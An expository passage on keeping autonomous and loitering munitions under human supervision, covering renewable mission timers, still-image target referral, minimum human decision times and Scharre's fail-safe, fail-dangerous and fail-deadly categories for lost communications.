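With a renewable mission, a munition might search for ten minutes and continue only if a person sends a signed message. The link has to work for only a few seconds in each period. The person revokes the order by sending nothing, so jamming cannot keep the attack going, as it could by blocking an abort command. The munition still needs a safe way to end its search, and the person needs fresh information about the area to avoid renewing out of habit.

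Requiring a person to renew each munition's time limit can also become impractical when there are many munitions. With 100 in the air and a ten-minute limit, someone would have to renew one every six seconds. A commander could instead renew the whole group at once. That would leave time to consider a ceasefire or a pattern of errors, but not to check what is beside each target.

A munition can refer doubtful targets to a person over a low-bandwidth link if it sends a still picture instead of video. A 50-kilobyte image takes 40 seconds to send at 10 kilobits per second, which is acceptable for a parked radar but too long for many moving vehicles. The operator also sees only the targets that the software rates as doubtful, and so would not catch errors it makes with high confidence. Scharre cites research in which image-recognition software identified pictures resembling static or wavy lines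 as animals or other objects with more than 99.6% confidence.

To prevent rubber-stamping, Americans for Responsible Innovation propose a minimum time for a human decision. Operational commanders could receive waivers, and time-critical defence would be excluded. Full autonomy would be an exception tailored to the mission. The group argues that an operator needs at least a few seconds. A few seconds may interrupt a reflex, but participants in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment had 7 or 10 seconds just to identify an aircraft. A supervisor who also has to look for people near the target would need longer.

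Devitt considers a weapon that aborts by itself when, for example, a child walks into the targeted building. This feature could prevent some attacks even under jamming, and it is hard to see why a force would reject it if it worked. But it is another rule written in advance, so it covers only the dangers that its designers foresaw and its sensors can detect.

Every supervised weapon also needs a rule for what to do when it loses contact with its operators. Scharre distinguishes three types of weapon by this rule. A "fail-safe" weapon attacks only targets that people have already approved, a "fail-dangerous" one may also use limited lethal force to defend itself, and a "fail-deadly" one may attack new targets it finds. An enemy can end supervision of a fail-deadly weapon at any moment by jamming its communications, so planners have to set its limits as tightly as they would for an unsupervised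 weapon.
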